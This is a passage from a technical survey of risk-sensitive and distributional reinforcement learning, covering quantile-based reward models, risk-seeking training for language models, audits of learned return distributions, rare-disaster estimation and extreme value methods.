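A reward model can itself supply the distribution. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) addresses what it calls hidden context, where the people who compare responses may base their judgements on information that the reward model doesn't receive, such as their own values. The proposed reward model learns a distribution of scores for each response instead of the usual single score. This distribution helps reveal when hidden context is present and lets a designer choose responses by a low quantile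 instead of the average.

Suppose 80% of annotators would give a response 10 points and the rest would give it −20, while everyone would give a blander response 3 points. The divisive response has the higher average, 4 points against 3, but the bland one ranks higher by the 0.1 quantile, which is 3 for the bland response and −20 for the divisive one.

The calculation is the same as for the shortcut, where the spread came from crashes that happen on only some trips. Here it comes from annotators who would disagree about the same response every time. Caution therefore protects people who strongly object, and at level 0.1 any group of more than a tenth of the annotators can in effect veto a response. This is useful if the group has noticed a real harm, but less useful if its members misread the question or dislike the style.

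It also requires an accurate distribution, which comparisons may not provide. A comparison records which response someone preferred but not by how much, so the −20 has to come partly from the reward model's assumptions. The paper leaves open under what conditions its method recovers the true distribution.

### Taking risks to solve harder problems

In training for mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so a response earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Researchers commonly report pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This equals the expected best reward from k tries, which is what the bold power weighting gives when rewards are 0 or 1.

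*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training should be risk-seeking because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few familiar kinds of answer. Ordinary training tends to strengthen those answers and may never find better ones. *CurveRL* (2026) analyses the same idea using the convex form of exponential utility. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the certainty equivalent is

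(1/a) log(1 + p(exp(a) − 1)).

Its slope shows how much the objective gains from a small improvement in p. With a = 3, the slope is 5.3 for a hard question with p = 0.01 and 0.35 for an easy one with p = 0.9. A small improvement on the hard question therefore raises the objective about fifteen times as much as the same improvement on the easy one, while under the plain average both raise it equally.

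The slope stays above zero even for easy questions, which the 2025 paper presents as an advantage over most methods that train directly for pass@k. Suppose such a method samples 16 answers to a question and uses k = 4. If at least 13 are correct, any four must include a correct one, so the method stops learning from that question, even though pass@1 may be only 81 per cent.

*RiskPO* (2025) seems to contradict this work because it attributes wider exploration to a risk-averse objective. It reports better results than GRPO, a widely used training method, in mathematics, programming and tasks that combine text and images. The findings probably differ because the two approaches measure risk over different things. RiskPO groups questions into bundles, and low-scoring bundles will tend to contain the hard questions. Giving the worst bundles extra weight therefore has much the same effect as giving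 extra weight to rare successes on a hard question.

Taking risks is practical in this kind of training because a wrong answer wastes only computing time. If each attempt has probability p = 0.01 of being correct, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including a correct answer, and the checker discards the wrong ones. If a robot tried a hundred risky routes, each crash could damage the robot or its surroundings.

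## Can the learned tail of the distribution be trusted?

Every rule for choosing cautiously depends on the agent's learned return distributions. Errors in these distributions can make the agent avoid harmless actions or take dangerous ones. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, measured such errors by restarting simple video games thousands of times from the same position and comparing the results with the networks' predictions. Depending on the game, 66 to 84 per cent of the largest risk trade-offs that QR-DQN networks predicted between two actions were false.

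### Testing predicted trade-offs

Two actions involve a trade-off if one does better at some quantile levels and the other does better at others. Prasad measures its size as

Δ = W − |m₁ − m₂|,

where W is the average gap between the two quantile functions and m₁ and m₂ are the means. If one action returns at least as much at every level, Δ is zero, and cautious and bold agents rank the two alike. The safe route and the shortcut differ by 28 over the lowest 5 per cent of levels and by 2 over the rest, so W is 3.3. Their means differ by 0.5, so Δ is 2.8.

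The main audit covered 33 training runs of QR-DQN, C51 and implicit quantile networks on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games with some randomness. For each trained agent, Prasad ranked 2,000 states by their predicted Δ and examined 49 of them, including 14 from the top 2 per cent. From each of the 49, Prasad ran the game 2,000 times for each of the two actions with the highest predicted means, letting the agent play normally after the first move. Including follow-up tests, the total was 2,450 states and 9.6 million simulated continuations.

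Two finite samples from the same distribution will show a positive Δ by chance. Prasad therefore counted a trade-off as confirmed only if the simulated Δ exceeded the Δ between two halves of one action's continuations. Prasad counted a prediction as refuted only if the predicted Δ exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the values obtained by resampling the simulated returns. Both tests allowed for the number of comparisons and could typically detect real trade-offs above about 0.07.

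| Share of top 2% predictions refuted | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| Implicit quantile network | 64% | 79% | 40% |

None of the 1,617 states in these runs had a confirmed trade-off. In a fifth of QR-DQN's top-ranked Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return, yet the predicted Δ was as high as 0.44.

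Prasad also shuffled QR-DQN's predictions randomly among the audited states. The tests then refuted 81 per cent of the largest predictions, compared with 79 per cent before shuffling. This is weaker evidence than it looks that QR-DQN cannot locate risk. The games had hardly any real trade-offs large enough to detect, so a large prediction would be wrong in almost any state, even if the network had some skill at locating risk.

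An audit that never confirms a trade-off might be too weak to detect one. To rule this out, Prasad built a corridor in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.5 and a fair gamble with the same mean, with the stakes visible on screen. The audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had stakes of zero. Choosing by the network's CVaR gave the safer action at least 99 per cent of the time. With stakes as low as 0.05, the audit still confirmed at least 96 per cent of the real trade-offs. So these networks can learn risks that are visible and common, but the audit doesn't show how well they do when a few real risks are mixed with many false ones.

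### What the audit means for cautious agents

Training agents to be risk-averse did not make their predictions more accurate. Prasad trained QR-DQN agents to choose actions by CVaR at α = 0.25 at every step, and the tests refuted 88 to 98 per cent of the agents' largest predicted trade-offs.

Even a false Δ of 0.2 can change a cautious choice. It means that one action's shortfall relative to the other averages 0.1 over all quantile levels, counting the shortfall as zero wherever the action is not worse. If the whole shortfall lies in the worst tenth of outcomes, it lowers that action's CVaR at α = 0.1 by 1 relative to the other's.

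Prasad also checked whether acting on the predictions would help, using top-ranked states in which the two actions' simulated CVaRs really differed. In Breakout, choosing by QR-DQN's CVaR at α = 0.1 gave the safer action in 81 per cent of 27 such states, compared with 44 per cent when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, CVaR gave the safer action in 34 per cent of 35 states, compared with 63 per cent for the mean. In Asterix, the two did about equally well. Prasad found no signal that a user could use to predict how CVaR would compare with the mean.

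These results concern false alarms and provide little evidence about missed dangers, because the games contained few dangers and 2,000 continuations have only an 18 per cent chance of including a one-in-10,000 event. Prasad also did not compare how often cautious and risk-neutral agents lost the game. The audit is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that a robot had fewer collisions at a more cautious setting, but it undermines using a predicted distribution to explain where the danger is.

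### Few samples at the extremes

Even with a fixed policy and complete returns, low quantiles are harder to estimate than the median. The standard error of a quantile at level τ, estimated from n independent returns, is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f,

where f is the probability density at that quantile. For 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the standard error is 0.04 at the median and 0.20 at level 0.0025, the lowest of QR-DQN's 200 levels.

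Adding more quantiles can make the extreme estimates less reliable. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the largest error at any quantile level grows at most in proportion to √(N/n), where N is the number of quantiles and n is the number of samples per state and action. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the same scaling for an agent that updates its estimates step by step. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports that the average error across levels need not grow with N. Growth with N affects measures that emphasise the largest errors, and it appears when rewards near the ends of their range become rare.

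All three analyses assume a fixed policy, a table of states, and rewards that can fall anywhere within their range, so they don't cover a crash whose return is separated from ordinary returns by a wide gap. That case matters most for safety.

### Losing a disaster between quantiles

Using a finite number of quantiles adds an error that more data can't remove. For a fixed policy in a known environment without discounting, Marthe and colleagues bound the resulting error in a utility or quantile-weighted value by

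L × H × R / (2N),

where H is the number of steps, R is the range of possible returns, and L is the steepest slope of the utility or distortion function. For CVaR at α = 0.1, L is 10. With 200 quantiles and returns that span 30, the bound is 0.75 for one step and 7.5 for ten. At forty steps it reaches 30, the whole range, and guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 over a hundred steps would take 15,000 quantiles.

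Marthe and colleagues tested the error bound on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1, using 1,000 quantiles. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the bound is 24.5. The measured error was smaller by a constant factor, but it grew with the square of the number of steps, as the theory predicts.

The error can build up over many steps. Suppose a journey has 100 steps, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that ends it, so the overall chance of disaster is 9.5 per cent. QR-DQN's lowest quantile level is 0.25 per cent, so at the last step every output settles at the normal return and none represents the disaster. One step earlier, the backup mixes a new 0.1 per cent chance of disaster with a stored distribution that contains none, and the outputs leave it out again. This repeats back to the start, where the network predicts a completely safe journey. Ordinary Q-learning would avoid this mistake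 because its averages include every loss. C51 could also keep the small probabilities if its grid extended far enough.

Errors accumulate similarly with discounting. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) bounds the error in the mean and finds that learning from stored estimates adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) shows that the guarantee improves considerably when outcomes are nearly deterministic, but an agent has less need of a risk measure in such cases.

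### Quantile curves that cross

A network's quantile estimates can fall as the level rises, which a true quantile function never does. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that standard networks estimate each level separately, with nothing to keep the estimates in order. The problem is worse early in training, when data is scarce. If the estimates at levels 0.1 and 0.3 are −4 and −12, an agent that uses only the 0.1 estimate underestimates the danger.

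The network of Zhou and colleagues keeps its quantiles in order by estimating the lowest one and then adding increments that can't be negative. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also uses non-negative outputs for this purpose. But quantiles in the right order can still all be wrong. Across 55 Atari games, Zhou and colleagues' network had a mean score of 1,724 per cent of human performance, compared with 1,207 per cent for an improved implicit quantile network, but its median was lower, at 212 per cent compared with 224. These scores don't show whether the tails were more accurate. The network also starts at level 0.001, so it leaves out rarer disasters.

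### Learning from moving estimates

An agent that bootstraps, or learns from its own estimates, can copy errors from one state to another. Its policy also changes during training. If it crashes on 10 per cent of trips early in training but only 1 per cent later, the distributions stored for earlier states may still reflect the old crash rate, and the agent would then overestimate its current risk.

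Prasad suspects this combination of bootstrapping, a changing policy and neural-network approximation, because all three types of network share it. The errors seem to come from training. Other runs of the same algorithm on the same game reproduced a median of only 3.8 per cent of the size of a top prediction. More training didn't reduce the errors. For QR-DQN in Breakout, the refuted share was 81 per cent after 500,000 steps and 83 per cent after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The same architecture could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly. But the agents in the corridor also bootstrapped while their policies changed, and they ranked the risks well, so bootstrapping with a changing policy doesn't always cause large errors.

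### A disaster that never happens in training

If a disaster strikes one trip in 10,000, the probability that n independent trips include none is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ:

| Training trips | Expected disasters | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 10 million steps, equivalent to 10,000 episodes at the maximum length of 1,000 steps. More than a third of agents trained for that long would never experience such a disaster. Like the agent that had never crashed on the shortcut, they would judge the road safe.

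An agent may still misjudge the risk of a disaster after seeing it once. If the agent learns only from its latest 1,000 trips, its memory will contain no disaster about 90 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the disaster will make up at least one trip in 1,000, ten times its true rate of one in 10,000, so the learned risk would swing between too low and too high.

The parametric uncertainty here is large. After 10,000 trips without a disaster, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of a disaster is still about 3 in 10,000. If the road normally returns 10 and a disaster returns −200, CVaR at α = 0.1 could be anywhere from 9.4 to 10, and the certainty equivalent under exponential utility with a = 0.1 anywhere from −119 to 10.

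### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme value theory estimates rare losses from more common ones. For many distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding u by more than y, given a loss above u, is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

In the generalized Pareto approximation of the tail, σ sets the scale, and a larger ξ makes extreme losses more likely. A low threshold provides more data, but *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) warns that the approximation may not hold there.

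Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended that method to neural networks in October 2026. Their agent trades an asset to offset the payout of an option, and training minimises the average of the worst 0.1 per cent of losses. Only 50 of 50,000 simulated market paths produce losses that extreme. Their algorithm tests thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles, which leave 500 to 10,000 losses to fit the curve to. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm uses ordinary CVaR.

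The new method and ordinary CVaR training gave the same average loss on ordinary paths. On 3,000 paths chosen for extreme option payouts, the new method reduced the average loss from 17.5 to 10.0 and the 95th percentile from 49 to 35. The advantage persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. However, in a separate comparison of four training runs, both methods ended with similar CVaR at the 0.1 per cent level on validation data, so the gain on the extreme-payout paths may have come with larger losses on others.

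Other methods build the fitted tail into the learned return distribution. *EX-DRL* (2024) uses ordinary quantiles for most returns and a generalised Pareto distribution for the worst ones. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) also fits the tail separately because samples there are scarce.

Gao and colleagues apply the theory to a separate safety cost and replay extreme episodes more often. In simulated navigation and movement tasks, their agents quickly brought the average cost below a limit of 25 and kept it there, though accidents could still have occurred. Gao and colleagues also reuse old data by multiplying each cost by the action's new probability divided by its old one. A cost of 100 from an action that is now half as likely becomes 50. This correction can preserve an average, but it distorts the sizes of the losses used to fit the tail.

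Extrapolation works only if extreme losses follow the same pattern as smaller ones. Suppose a tenth of trips have delays that cost more than 10, with an average excess of 2 and ξ = 0. The fitted average for the worst 0.1 per cent of trips is

10 + 2 × (1 + log 100) = 19.2 + 2 = 21.2.

If one trip in 10,000 also ends in a crash with a loss of 1,000, the true average is about 119, but no curve fitted to delays would reveal the crash.

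### Using disagreement between networks

Training several networks gives a rough measure of parametric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) splits the total variance of the networks' quantile estimates into two parts. The variance between networks at each quantile level, averaged over levels, measures parametric uncertainty. The variance of the networks' average quantile function across levels measures intrinsic uncertainty.

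Suppose two networks each have 20 outputs for the shortcut. One has learned the crash, and the other predicts 10 at every level. The variance across all 40 outputs is 21.9, of which 11.25 comes from disagreement between the networks. An agent could respond to this disagreement by gathering more data or asking for help. The driving agent in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) asks an expert for advice when its networks disagree, and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) combines an ensemble of such networks with CVaR.

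If neither network's training data includes a crash, both may predict a return of 10, and their disagreement is then zero. An ensemble is therefore better at detecting unfamiliar states than at detecting unseen outcomes in familiar states. In Prasad's audit, averaging five networks reduced the share of top predictions that were refuted from 95 to 81 per cent in Breakout and from 95 to 57 per cent in Asterix, but only from 100 to 98 per cent in Seaquest. The average recovered eight real trade-offs in Breakout and none in the other games.

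### Creating bad episodes on purpose

A designer who controls the training conditions can make rare dangers more common. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in 10,000 trips to one in 100 cuts the number of trips needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it from about 30,000 to 300. The algorithm must then give each disastrous trip a hundredth of its usual weight, or the agent will overestimate the danger.

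Greenberg and colleagues tested this approach in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The car makes an emergency stop with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so about 4 per cent of episodes include one. Their algorithm learned to sample more turns and emergency stops, but still drew a fifth of each batch from the original conditions. It improved the average return in the worst 1 per cent of episodes by 28 per cent over the baselines, and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had.

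The correction weights were limited to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable. An episode the algorithm samples ten times too often should have a weight of 1/10, so a weight of 1/5 counts it twice as much as it should. This errs towards caution, but it means the corrected data no longer gives the true probabilities.

### Checking predictions before relying on them

Prasad recommends simulating the decisions where a predicted risk would change the agent's choice, because a general calibration check can miss errors there. When Prasad rescaled the networks' predictions to match simulated trade-offs, the corridor predictions remained useful. In MinAtar, the rescaling shrank the largest predictions to 12 to 22 per cent of their original size, and the network passed mainly because it no longer predicted trade-offs. This correction was right because the games had almost no trade-offs, but it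 did not help a cautious agent choose.

The simulations used to check predicted risk can also be misleading. In Prasad's first attempt, copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so every continuation was identical and all predicted risk looked false. A later attempt with 200 continuations per action appeared to confirm two thirds of the predictions, but only because of sampling noise. Even the 2,000 continuations per action in the final attempt would usually miss a one-in-10,000 disaster. A 95 per cent chance of seeing one requires about 30,000 continuations per action.

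A robot or a patient can't return to exactly the same state thousands of times, so such checks usually depend on a simulator. A simulator trained only to predict average returns correctly can hide the risk, as the example from Kastner and colleagues showed. If the simulator leaves out a type of accident, neither targeted sampling nor more continuations will reveal it.
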